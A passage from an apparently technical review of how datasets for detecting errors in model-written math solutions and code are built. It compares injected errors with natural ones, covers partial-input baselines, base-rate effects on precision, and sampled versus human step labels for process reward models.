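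But the two scores aren't comparable. The rule-made part includes the correct solutions, so a detector loses points there for false alarms. The other part contains only wrong solutions, and a program that rejects everything would get a perfect score on it. GPT-4o does reject a lot, as the breakdown for the grade-school problems of GSM8K shows. (Singh and colleagues call these figures F1 scores, but they behave like simple percentages, and combining them as such reproduces the overall scores.)

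| Share of solutions flagged as wrong | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions (false alarms) | 31% | 5% | 6% |
| Numbers replaced | 96% | 89% | 94% |
| Operators swapped | 93% | 72% | 79% |
| Numbers swapped | 92% | 85% | 84% |
| Step deleted | 87% | 54% | 71% |
| Steps reordered | 84% | 38% | 51% |
| Unrelated step inserted | 67% | 33% | 54% |
| Small models' errors | 73% | 52% | 76% |

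On these problems, the errors that change a number or an operator are *less* stealthy than the small models' errors. This holds for all three detectors in the table and for six of the nine detectors with figures for both kinds of error. The false-alarm rate can't explain the difference, because each column shows a single detector, whose false-alarm rate is the same for both kinds.

Singh and colleagues' examples show why these edits are easy to catch. One altered solution contains "8 − 8 = 4" and another "12 × 4 = 8". In a third, somebody needs to do 76 tasks a month "because 50 / 10 = 5". A detector can reject each of these lines without reference to the problem.

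The errors produced by the other three rules seem stealthier, but this is partly because of how they are labelled. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that reordering or deleting a step doesn't introduce an explicit reasoning error. In their example of a deletion, the solution no longer explains that 12 − 4 = 8 months are left for earning money, but the next line still divides by 8 and everything in it is correct. GPT-4 may approve such a solution simply because it grades leniently.

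The small models' errors aren't always stealthy either, because the stealth of a natural error depends on who made it and on what problem. On the entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 0.99 on these errors, which corresponds to catching about 98% of them. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the small models' poor attempts at such hard questions, and add that GPT-4o often rejects correct solutions there too.

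Errors by a more capable model can be harder to spot. When GPT-4o judged its own wrong solutions to problems from MATH, its detection score was 0.76, compared with 0.94 for the small models' errors. GPT-4's two scores were nearly the same (0.91 and 0.90). GPT-4o's own failures presumably came from harder problems, so its lower score may be due more to the difficulty of those problems than to any special trouble detecting its own mistakes.

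MWP-MISTAKE gives some support to the claim that crude injected errors lack stealth, at least on easy problems and for models from 2023 and 2024. It doesn't show what a detector trained on it would learn, because Singh and colleagues only prompted existing models with a few examples.

Such a detector could often spot an error by recognising the solution's author, because the small models' errors come from Llama 2, Mixtral and Phi-3, while the correct solutions come from the original datasets or from GPT-4. The published examples by Mixtral and Phi-3 contain another mark: the last calculation ends in a row of hash signs instead of a number, because the prompt told the models to keep the final answer out of the reasoning.

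### Testing for marks by hiding part of the input

The usual test for marks is a partial-input baseline. A researcher removes something that a detector needs to find errors without relying on marks, such as the question, then trains a classifier on what is left. If the classifier still does much better than chance, the remaining text contains marks. The method comes from natural language inference, where *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) introduced it for data written by people.

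In the shop problem, the numbers of pencils and pens appear only in the question, so the £0.60 solution looks correct on its own. A detector that does equally well with the question hidden therefore can't be catching errors of this kind.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on existing detectors in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a PRM picked the best. A single solution was correct 64.4% of the time. The PRM's picks were correct 66.5% of the time on average, and 66.1% when the question was hidden from the PRM, so most of its small gain remained without the question.

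These detectors can detect some mismatches between a question and a solution, since their scores changed more when Xu and colleagues altered the numbers in the question or attached a different question. Many wrong solutions also contain a false calculation that is visible without the question. The result suggests that the PRM rarely catches misreadings, or that misreadings rarely determined which of the 16 solutions was best.

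*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, which scores each answer only by how many words it shares with a reference answer. On HaluEval, whose hallucinated answers ChatGPT wrote on request, this score ranked a random wrong answer and a random correct one in the right order 98% of the time. On two datasets where models had answered freely, it did no better than chance (50%). The 98% somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a detector in use wouldn't have the reference answer, but it still shows that a high score on HaluEval proves little.

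Length also predicts natural errors, so a baseline that beats guessing doesn't always mean that something is wrong with the dataset. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple rules based on length rivalled complex detectors on answers that models had written freely. In *HalluCXR* (2026), the length of models' chest X-ray descriptions predicted hallucinations almost as well as length combined with the model's confidence and two other features (0.843 and 0.858, where 0.5 is chance). A longer description contains more claims, so it has more chances to be wrong.

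Description length is a useful clue only if it also works in the material a detector is meant for. It is unreliable even in *HalluCXR*, where the shortest fifth of the descriptions had more hallucinations than the next fifth (59% and 35%), mainly because one of the models wrote short descriptions that were often wrong.

A baseline that is given only the solution can score at chance even when injection has left a mark. If a program changes a price in the solution but not in the question, the mark is the mismatch between the two, which the baseline can't detect without the question.

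### Removing the marks

The most direct remedy is to process correct solutions the same way as wrong ones. If a model rewrites step 3 to insert an error, the builder also has it rewrite step 3 of correct solutions without changing the content. Both kinds of solution then contain a step in the model's style, so that style no longer distinguishes them. The builder has to check the rewritten correct steps, since the model may accidentally introduce errors into some of them. Some marks can also remain, because an instruction to be wrong may produce longer or vaguer text than an instruction to rephrase.

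Human editing can also leave marks. For some of the datasets in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts reviewed flaws that models had inserted on request and improved or rewrote some of them, which should make the flaws more convincing. But if experts edit only the flawed solutions, their writing style shows which solutions are flawed.

Another control is to pair each wrong solution with a correct one for the same question, so that a detector can't succeed by learning that hard questions usually have wrong answers. But pairing controls only for what the two solutions share. The financial answers in *Beyond Binary Detection* were paired by question and source text, yet length still distinguished the wrong answers from the correct ones.

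A builder can also delete items that are too easy to guess. *HypoNLI* (2020) explored this for natural language inference by removing training examples whose surface patterns reveal their labels. In error data, deleting every wrong solution with a visible false calculation would remove a mark of injection, but it would also remove a common kind of real mistake.

When a mark can't be removed, researchers can group items by that mark and report results for each group. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for length, which was a clue because the share of hallucinations rose from 45% in the shortest quarter of outputs to 70% in the longest. Within each quarter, the detector still ranked a random hallucination above a random sound output at least 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the detector doesn't only measure length, but it isn't the proof the paper claims. Outputs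 in the longest quarter range from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still help the detector there.

Error datasets use these controls unevenly. MWP-MISTAKE pairs its rule-made errors with the originals, but it does not pair the small models' errors this way, and Singh and colleagues report no test with the question hidden. Chi and Wang come closer to the rewriting control. They use the same model to put both correct and faulty logic solutions into prose, although its prompt reveals which steps are faulty. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* recommended that every future dataset report include partial-input results. In the recent work on hallucinations, later users of a dataset have run most of these checks, after others had already trained and ranked detectors on it.

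## Whether training on injected errors carries over to real ones

The most direct test of the argument is to train a detector on injected errors and run it on real ones. Researchers building software bug detectors had done this by 2022. Detectors that were over 90% accurate on injected bugs had a precision of 2% on real code in one study and under 10% in another, so more than nine in ten of their warnings were false.

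In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) attribute detectors' poor performance on real errors to *distribution shift*, a difference between the examples a detector is trained on and those it is used on. Real errors may be of different kinds than injected ones, occur in different places, or be much rarer. The correct work around them may also look different, for example because it comes from projects the detector has never seen.

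### One bug detector, three test sets

The main example is variable misuse, where a programmer writes one variable's name in place of another's, such as "width × width" instead of "width × height" for the area of a rectangle. He et al. trained a classifier on Python functions, half of them correct and half with a randomly injected misuse, and then tested it on three sets.

| Bugs in the test set | Share of faulty functions | Result |
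|---|---|---|
| Injected | Half | Nearly perfect |
| Real, from GitHub | Half | Recall 56 points lower, precision 7 points lower |
| Real, from GitHub | Very small | Precision of 3% |

The detector lost most of its recall but little of its precision when real bugs replaced the injected ones in the test set. Adding correct code to the test set reduced precision to 3% without changing recall.

### How much of the fall the base rate explains

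Precision can therefore collapse without any difference between injected and real errors. Take again the detector with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, whose precision was 90% when half the items were faulty. If only one in 100 is faulty, its precision is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

He and colleagues cite an estimate of about 2,000 correct programs for every buggy one. At that ratio, the same detector's precision is below half a percent. For half of its warnings to be right, it could raise a false alarm on only about one in 2,200 correct programs.

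One test set had 336 functions with a real variable misuse and 61,539 without. The published results imply that a detector trained only on injected bugs found 119 of the 336 and raised about 3,350 false alarms, for a precision of 3.4%. Even if it had found all 336 with the same number of false alarms, its precision would have been only 9%.

More realistic injection can't fix low precision by itself. He et al. also trained a different kind of detector, a graph neural network, on bugs from BugLab, a system that learns which bugs to inject instead of choosing them at random. Recall on real variable misuses was 51%, compared with 36% after training on random bugs, but precision was about 1% in both cases.

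### Training in two phases

As a remedy, He and colleagues propose training the detector on injected bugs first and real ones afterwards. For variable misuse, the first phase uses about 147,000 injected bugs, each paired with the correct original. The second uses 626 real bugs, taken from fixes in the history of open-source projects, and 118,888 correct functions from the same projects. The detector learns the basics of the task from the large, balanced first set, then learns from the second what real bugs look like and how rare they are.

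The table compares this method with alternatives on the test set described above. The counts follow from the published precision and recall.

| Training data | Bugs found, of 336 | False alarms, of 61,539 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs, balanced | 119 | 3,350 | 3% |
| Injected and real bugs mixed together | 81 | 1,350 | 6% |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | – |
| Two phases, with injected bugs in both | 21 | 38 | 36% |
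| Two phases, with real bugs in the second | 46 | 25 | 65% |

The last two rows make the most useful comparison, because they use the same procedure and base rate and differ only in whether the second phase used injected or real bugs. With a few hundred real bugs, the detector found more than twice as many of the test bugs as it did with injected ones, and it raised fewer false alarms. It therefore learned something from the real bugs that it hadn't learned from the injected ones.

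The injected bugs were still necessary. After training on real bugs only, the detector never flagged anything, probably because 626 examples among more than 100,000 correct functions were too few to start from. Training on injected and real bugs together also worked badly, since the injected bugs outnumbered the real ones by more than 200 to 1.

Much of the improvement in precision comes from flagging less code. The two-phase detector finds 46 bugs and misses 86% of all the bugs, while the detector trained on balanced injected data finds 119. Flagging less doesn't explain the whole improvement, because average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds, was also three to four times as high as after training on injected bugs alone. Correct code contributed to this gain. When He and colleagues kept the real bugs the same but increased the amount of correct code in the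 second phase from a 1:1 ratio to the natural one, average precision rose from 7 to 21.

The method also worked for wrong operators, such as "<" in place of "<=". Using real bugs instead of injected ones in the second phase raised recall from 6% to 44% and precision from 27% to 52%. However, when He and colleagues ran the detector on other open-source projects and checked 100 of its operator warnings, only 6 were bugs and 80 were code quality issues, mostly comparisons that work but break Python's conventions. The real training data included such cases as bugs, so some of the gain may come from the detector learning these conventions rather than how programmers go wrong.

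For variable misuse, the same check found 50 bugs, 10 code quality issues and 40 false alarms, a precision close to that on the test set. For swapped arguments, 80 of the 100 warnings were false alarms.

### What later work on code adds

Recent studies of security flaws show that detectors trained on real errors can still fail on new code. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) cites an experiment in which the precision of VulDeePecker, a flaw detector, fell from 86.9% to 11.1% on real code. Retraining on real code raised its precision only to 18%, according to *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025). *Data and Context Matter* also cites an experiment in which several kinds of detector had an F1 of 49% on software projects seen in training and 9.4% on unseen ones.

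Real datasets can also have worse labels than injected ones. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) examined BigVul, a collection of real security flaws and their repairs. In 94% of its pairs, the "vulnerable" and "repaired" functions were identical apart from spacing. A model trained on BigVul was 78% accurate on held-out BigVul data but 52% accurate on an independent test, where guessing gives 50%. The same model scored 77% on that test when trained on a cleaned combination of seven real datasets, and 87% when the training data also included flaws written by a language model.

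The gain suggests that training on injected errors helps with real ones, but part of it may come from recognising patterns in the generator's output. The same generator wrote some of the test functions, because there were too few real examples of certain flaws.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compares injected and real errors in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while keeping everything else the same. Twelve language models read a specification and one design, and had to say whether the design was faulty. For each of 42 specifications, there was a correct design, a faulty one that a language model wrote while trying to get it right, and a faulty one that a program made by changing a single operator.

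| Pooled results for 12 reviewers | Injected bugs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed, of 504 | 9 (1.8%) | 28 (5.6%) |
| Correct designs rejected | 21% | 22% |

Real bugs were about three times as stealthy as injected ones, though the reviewers still caught 94% of them. The reviewers hadn't trained on the injected bugs, so the difference can't come from their having learned the wrong patterns. Mahmud suggests that changing an operator leaves a single visible error, whereas a model's own bug is part of code that was written to look right.

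The base rate of faulty designs matters more for these reviewers than the difference between bugs. On the full set of 114 specifications, the reviewers wrongly rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs. GPT-5.4 missed 3.5% of the bugs but rejected 29% of the correct designs. If one design in 100 were faulty, about 3% of GPT-5.4's warnings would be right, compared with a little over a third for Claude Haiku 5.5, the most accurate reviewer.

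Mahmud's checks also show that bad labels can make real errors look harder to detect than they are. In six pairs, the "faulty" design was equivalent to the correct one and had failed its test only because of how the simulator worked. Before Mahmud removed them, these pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers had "missed".

Other researchers try to create bugs the way real ones arise. In *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025), a language model adds a feature to existing software, and changes that accidentally break tests become the bugs. Training on 1,200 of these bugs gave results 2% better than training on 3,000 from other datasets, although the models were learning to repair bugs rather than detect them. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reverses real repairs and trains a model on the reversed pairs to turn correct code into buggy code.

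### Teaching a model to catch its own mistakes

Wu and colleagues used injected errors to try to teach a language model to notice and correct mistakes while it solves a problem. They wanted to avoid the heavy computation of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. They took small versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 and trained one copy of each on only correct solutions, and another on a set in which 20% of the solutions had one to four errors injected at random steps.

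Each wrong step was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The training procedure masked the wrong step, which means leaving it out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so that the model wouldn't learn to write errors. The model still received the wrong step as input, and it had to predict that phrase and the correct step.

The first task was to multiply four-digit numbers step by step. Wu and colleagues examined the mistakes of models trained on correct solutions and wrote six types of error to imitate them. The table shows each type applied to the step 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252. All the results except the first are illustrations.

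| Type of error | Wrong result | Probability in additions | Probability in other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or drop a carry | 106,252 | 50% | 0% |
| Add a random number from −10 to 10 | 96,259 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Add a random number from −100 to 100 | 96,189 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Replace one digit with any other | 96,852 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Replace one digit with one at most 2 away | 94,252 | 12.5% | 25% |
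| Replace two neighbouring digits | 96,712 | 20% | 40% |

They tuned these probabilities to maximise the accuracy of a fourth model, Gemma 2.

The second task was Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid, in which every row, column and 2 × 2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4. The correct solutions filled a cell only when only one digit was possible there. Half of the injected errors were invalid moves, such as a second 3 in the same row. The other half filled a cell where more than one digit was still possible.

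Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one. The model only has to look for a repeated digit or a second candidate. Checking a multiplication step is as hard as doing it, so a model may fail to notice an error for that reason alone.

Training on injected errors raised the accuracy of the models' final answers by less than five points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 but not at all for Gemma 3.

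To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and had the error-trained copy continue them. The injection program had inserted some of the errors, and the copy trained on correct solutions had made the others while trying to solve the problem. The table shows how often the error-trained copy recognised the error in its next step.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
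|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognising an error often wasn't enough to correct it. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the injected errors but only 40% of the natural ones. Sometimes it flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

Wu and colleagues call the natural errors "on-policy", a term for errors made by the model being trained, but these errors came from another copy of the model, which had the same starting point but different training. The error-trained copy might do even worse on its own errors, because it would be more likely to repeat them.

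### Why coverage wasn't enough

The six types of injected error covered nearly all the natural errors that Wu and colleagues checked, so missing types are unlikely to explain this result. The researchers took 100 natural errors in multiplication from each model, returned to the point just before each error, and had the injection program produce 10,000 wrong versions of the next step. These included the exact natural error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for Gemma 3 and 96.0% for Llama 3.2.

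The program could therefore produce nearly all the natural errors when applied to the right step. But this test applied it to the steps where the model had gone wrong, whereas in training it was applied to random steps. Many of the training errors may have been in steps that are easy for the model, and so in contexts that poorly match those of natural errors.

When errors are injected at steps a model finds easy, the model can detect them with a shortcut, flagging any step whose result differs from the one it would have written. Suppose the model gets 95% of steps right. About 95 of 100 injected errors will fall on steps it would get right, so the shortcut catches them. It also catches most of the other five, because the injected result will rarely match the model's own wrong result. But it never catches errors the model made itself, because the written result is then the one the model would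 have written. The model can therefore score nearly 100% on injected errors and 0% on its own, however many types of error the training data covers.

Wu and colleagues didn't test whether their models learned this rule, but it would explain why the models often flag a mistake and then repeat it. It can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the natural errors in multiplication, though some of these may have been errors that only the related model would make.

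The injected errors also matched the natural ones better for Qwen2.5. At the steps where the models made errors, the injection program gave the exact natural error a probability of more than 15% in 70% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 30% for Gemma 3. Recognition in multiplication fell by 22 points for Qwen2.5 and 63 points for Gemma 3. This fits the idea that match matters more than coverage, but with only two models it may be a coincidence.

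Sudoku had the largest fall but has no coverage figure. Training used an even split of invalid and premature moves, and the natural errors may have had a different mix. A premature move can put the right digit in the cell, so a model that checks only for repeated digits would miss the error. The 94% and 8% figures show that recognition failed to carry over, but not that it failed despite good coverage.

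### When the detector isn't the solver

A model that looks for its own errors is in an unusually bad position, because those errors are steps that it already finds likely. Most detectors check somebody else's work. If a detector checks a step by redoing it, it misses only the solver's errors that it would repeat. Let s be the share of the solver's errors for which this is true. Then

recall = 1 − s

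s is close to 1 when a model checks its own work, but may be only a few percent for a detector with unrelated weaknesses. It probably falls in between for two language models with similar training data.

Experiments on synthetic word problems show how much harder a model's own errors can be to detect. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.2 (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses problems in which each solution step works out one quantity. The usual mistake is to start on a quantity that depends on another one still unknown. A probe like that of Goel and colleagues predicts whether a quantity can be worked out yet. It is right 99% of the time over all quantities, but only about 60% of the time when the model has just made its first mistake.

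*Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024) suggests that many of a model's mistakes are systematic, because its internal states already represent a quantity as ready to compute or as necessary when it isn't. A probe that reads those states will often be wrong in the same places.

The average of 99% is therefore a poor measure of how useful the probe is. When Ye and colleagues had the model redo each step that the probe flagged, accuracy on one set of hard problems rose only from 78% to 80%, while a perfect detector gave much larger gains.

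A separate detector avoids this problem, but injected errors can still mislead it. He and colleagues' detectors hadn't written any of the bugs, yet they lost 56 points of recall on real ones, so real bugs must differ from injected ones in ways that also affect a detector that didn't write them. But Chi and Wang's injected logic errors did help a separate detector with other models' natural errors in *ProcessBench*. A separate detector's performance would probably fall less than the very large drops Wu and colleagues found, but using one doesn't guarantee that training on injected errors carries over to real ones.

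### Practice at continuing from a flawed step

Two other studies report better results with injected errors. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) started each solution with a flawed step and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to continue from it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the flawed steps and was prompted to make one subtle error without mentioning it. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise.

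One flawed step gives each interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n. For a heptagon, this is 252 degrees instead of about 129, so a solver who works out the value can tell something is wrong.

Amjith and colleagues compared calculation errors, such as a dropped term, with reasoning errors, such as a misapplied rule. They tested each version of the model on 100 ordinary problems and 100 problems with a flawed first step.

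| Training | Ordinary problems solved | Solved after a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| Reinforcement without flawed steps | 41 | 19 |
| Reinforcement with calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| Reinforcement with reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| Reinforcement with both | 41 | 24 |

The order fits the view that training on deeper errors helps more, but the differences are tiny. Training on reasoning errors beat training on calculation errors by two problems. Even the gap between 24 and 19 could easily be due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of about four points. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the error bars overlap, but their conclusion still says the training "substantially" improves recovery.

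GPT-4o-mini also wrote the flawed steps in the test. The experiment therefore measures whether training on one model's injected errors helps with other errors injected by that model, not with natural ones. It also suggests that the training did little harm, since training on both kinds of error left accuracy on ordinary problems at 41%.

### Learning from corrected mistakes from the start

Ye and colleagues found much larger effects. They trained language models from scratch on the synthetic word problems, using a program that inserted a mistake before each solution step with some fixed probability. Each mistake was a mention of a quantity that the solver couldn't work out yet, followed by a marker that means "go back". Every model trained on the same amount of text, so a model that saw more mistakes saw fewer problems.

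Ye and colleagues also tried a cruder method for cases where no program can tell which quantities the solver could already work out. It inserts the name of a quantity from a later step of the solution. Sometimes the solver could already have worked out that quantity, so the insertion isn't a mistake.

| Inserted mistakes | Probability before each step | Accuracy on one set of hard problems | Average over all tests |
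|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78% | 92% |
| Real mistakes | 10% | 82% | 95% |
| Real mistakes | 50% | 95% | 98% |
| Crude mistakes | 10% | 88% | 96% |
| Crude mistakes | 50% | 55% | 75% |

Even crude injected errors helped in small numbers but did serious damage in large numbers, while real errors helped more as their number grew. This is evidence against the view that errors must be realistic to be useful, but it also shows that quality matters once injected errors make up a large part of the data.

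It also mattered when the model trained on mistakes. Ye and colleagues took a model already trained on correct solutions and trained it further on solutions with mistakes, using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. With a 20% chance of a mistake before each step, this never raised accuracy on the hard problems above the original 78%. Continuing to train all the weights, on as much text as in the original training, raised it to 89%.

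Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is a different skill from detecting them, and that a model needs to learn correction early. Their accuracy figures don't separate the two skills, though. A model trained on thousands of examples of computing a quantity too early may only have learned to make that mistake less often, which would also raise accuracy.

### What separates the successes from the failures

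The studies differ in what they trained, where the test errors came from and what they counted as success.

| Study | Model that trained on injected errors | Errors in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, injected bugs only | Separate detector | Programmers' | Recall 56 points lower than on injected bugs |
| He and colleagues, real bugs added | Separate detector | Programmers' | Precision up from 3% to 65%, lower recall |
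| Chi and Wang | Separate detector | Other models' | F1 up from 4.1 to 19.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | The solver | Its sibling's | Recognition 22 to 86 points lower than on injected errors |
| Amjith and colleagues | The solver | Injected by the same generator | 24 problems solved instead of 19 |
| Ye and colleagues | The solver, from scratch | Its own | Accuracy up from 78% to 95% on hard problems |

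The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Chi and Wang compare a detector before and after training and find an improvement, while Wu and colleagues compare a trained detector's results on injected and natural errors and find a gap. The same detector could show both results. If training raised the share of natural errors it caught from 5% to 20%, that would be a fourfold improvement, but the detector would still look like a failure if it caught 95% of injected errors.

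The variety of natural errors also differs. Ye and colleagues designed their problems to remove arithmetic and common-sense mistakes, which leaves mainly one way to go wrong, and their program injects exactly that mistake. The program inserted the mistakes at random steps, yet training on them still produced a large gain, which suggests that a poor match in context doesn't always ruin the training. But these models were trained on injected mistakes throughout, whereas those of Wu and colleagues were trained on them only in a short final stage.

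The evidence is clearest for adding real errors, because He and colleagues changed nothing else between their two versions of the second phase. Wu and colleagues considered training on the model's own errors but decided against it, because it would have required an accurate verifier and come close to the reinforcement learning they were trying to avoid. For multiplication, however, a calculator can label every step. A researcher could train one copy of Qwen2.5 on injected errors and another on the same number of errors from its sibling, then test both on new errors from the sibling. If the second copy did much better, the origin of the training errors would explain the difference. If both did badly, the cause would be the difficulty a model has in finding mistakes it tends to make itself.

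## Fixed datasets that are not built from patterns

Zou and colleagues object to datasets for being fixed only in the fifth premise of their argument, while the other four premises are about patterns and marks. Datasets whose errors come from neither simple rules nor plain prompts help separate the two objections.

| How the errors arise | Example | What reveals the error |
|---|---|---|
| A model tries to solve a problem | PRM800K, *ProcessBench* | People judge the steps |
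| A model tries to solve a problem | *Math-Shepherd* | Continuations from a step miss the right answer |
| Experts write or revise them | Part of *FindTheFlaws* | The expert notes the first error |
| A model trained to go wrong writes them | *EULER* | The final answer is wrong |
| A model breaks something while doing another job | *BugPilot* | A test fails |

### Natural errors with human labels

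PRM800K, from which *PRMBench* took its correct solutions, comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to 12,000 competition problems, and people labelled each step of 75,000 of these solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid.

When choosing solutions for PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues looked for "convincing" wrong ones, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best PRM at the time. They retrained that PRM several times during the collection. PRM800K is now fixed, but the weaknesses of the detector used to collect it affected which solutions it contains.

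Lightman and colleagues measured the benefit of this selection in a simulation with smaller models, using their large PRM instead of people to label the solutions. Choosing convincing solutions made the data about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random. But the largest selected set, with 200 of the 1,000 available solutions per problem, did slightly worse than expected from the trend, and they suspect a lack of diversity. Selecting for errors that are hard to spot can apparently reduce variety, and selecting by final answer also tends to exclude faulty solutions that reach the right answer.

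Zheng and colleagues trained a detector on PRM800K and tested it on *ProcessBench*, whose solutions come from twelve Qwen and Llama models, all more recent than PRM800K. Its average F1 was 56.5, compared with 42.1 for the best of five existing PRMs. A dataset frozen in 2023 was therefore still useful for detecting the errors of models from 2024, which counts against a strong version of the fifth premise. However, those models hadn't been trained against the detector, so their errors were new but not adapted to evade it. The detector located 53% of the errors in grade-school solutions but only 30% in Omni-MATH, the hardest subset. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted as a critic without that training, had an average F1 of 87.9.

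Dataset builders have little control over natural errors. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask their annotators to classify errors by type because they considered the task intractable. They also acknowledge that the 30% of solutions they discarded because annotators disagreed may include particularly challenging problems. Human labelling, like automatic filtering, can therefore remove hard-to-detect errors.

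### Labels from sampled continuations

Natural errors are cheap without human labels, so many builders estimate the labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, judge a step by whether a model can still get from it to the right answer. A second model, the completer, receives the problem and the solution up to that step, and finishes it N times. If k of the N continuations reach the right answer, there are two possible labels:

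- the *soft* label is k/N
- the *hard* label is 1 if k is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

*Math-Shepherd* used eight continuations per step and trained its detectors on hard labels. The table uses invented counts of successful continuations to show how this could go wrong in the shop problem.

| Step | Right answers | Soft label | Hard label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 of the £0.45 solution: pencils bring in £8 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | Correct | Wrong |
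| Step 2 of the £0.45 solution: pens bring in £10 | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong | Correct |
| Step 3 of the £0.60 solution, if the shop sold 20 of each item | 8 of 8 | 1 | Correct | Wrong |

In the first row, one continuation recalculates the pencil money and gets £0.40. This is enough to make the hard label "correct", so the first error appears to be in step 2. In the last row, the faulty method happens to give the right answer, so no number of continuations will reveal the error.

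The opposite mistake occurs when a step is right but the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the chance of a "correct" hard label is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With N = 8 and p = 0.1, a wrong step that the completer repairs one time in ten passes 57% of the time, and a right step from which it succeeds one time in ten fails 43% of the time. More sampling gives a better estimate of p but cannot distinguish the two steps, because p is the same for both.

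Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, explain the problem by distinguishing a PRM from a value model. A PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solver will succeed later. Sampled labels measure the second. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors from the same family of models on natural solutions with different labels, and tested them on *ProcessBench*:

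| Source of the labels | Solutions | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Sampling, their own data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge, same data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The second and third rows use identical solutions, so the difference between them must come from the labels. The detector trained on sampled labels did better on easy problems and much worse on hard ones. On OlympiadBench, it approved only 41% of the correct solutions, while the one trained on judged labels approved 97%, as we would expect if many correct steps had been labeled wrong because the completer couldn't finish the problem. PRM800K's lead is harder to attribute, because its solutions differ too, and Lightman and colleagues had chosen many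 of them for being convincing.

The sampled labels on the 860,000 solutions looked better on another test, in which Zhang and colleagues had each detector choose among eight solutions. The detector trained on those labels had the highest average accuracy, 65.9%, compared with 65.3% for judged labels and 64.9% for human labels, possibly because choosing well depends on predicting the right answer, which is closer to what sampled labels measure. But the detector trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data, whose labels also came from sampling, did worst (64.3%), and a simple majority vote beat all four (66.2%).

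So natural errors can still make poor training data. On Omni-MATH, a detector trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data had an F1 of 7.7, while Chi and Wang's detector, trained on 20,000 samples of injected logic errors, had an F1 of 16.0. This doesn't show that either source is better, because the two detectors started from different models and the published *Math-Shepherd* detector scored 23.8 on the same problems.

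Sampling also takes a lot of compute. *SCAN* (2025) names this and noise as the two main problems of sampled labels. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a method from OmegaPRM that uses less compute by finding the first error with binary search. The program samples continuations from the middle of a wrong solution, then searches the later half if any continuation succeeds and the earlier half if none does. For a 16-step solution, with eight continuations from each step sampled, this takes 32 continuations instead of 128. However, if the completer repairs an error in the earlier half, the program searches the wrong half.

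Builders have tried several ways to reduce the noise. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only when sampling and the judge agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the data survived, and a detector trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the judged data. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies step labels to writing software tests, compares a step's success rate with the rate just before it. In the shop problem, a fall from seven successes to one would expose the £8, but the comparison would miss the plain mean in the last row of the earlier table, where the success rate doesn't fall. When people checked 450 step labels for that project, they changed 46, or 10%.

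### Errors that experts write or revise

*FindTheFlaws* combines five datasets of long answers whose errors have different origins. It is meant for testing methods of supervising AI systems rather than for training detectors.

| Dataset | Items | Origin of the errors | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
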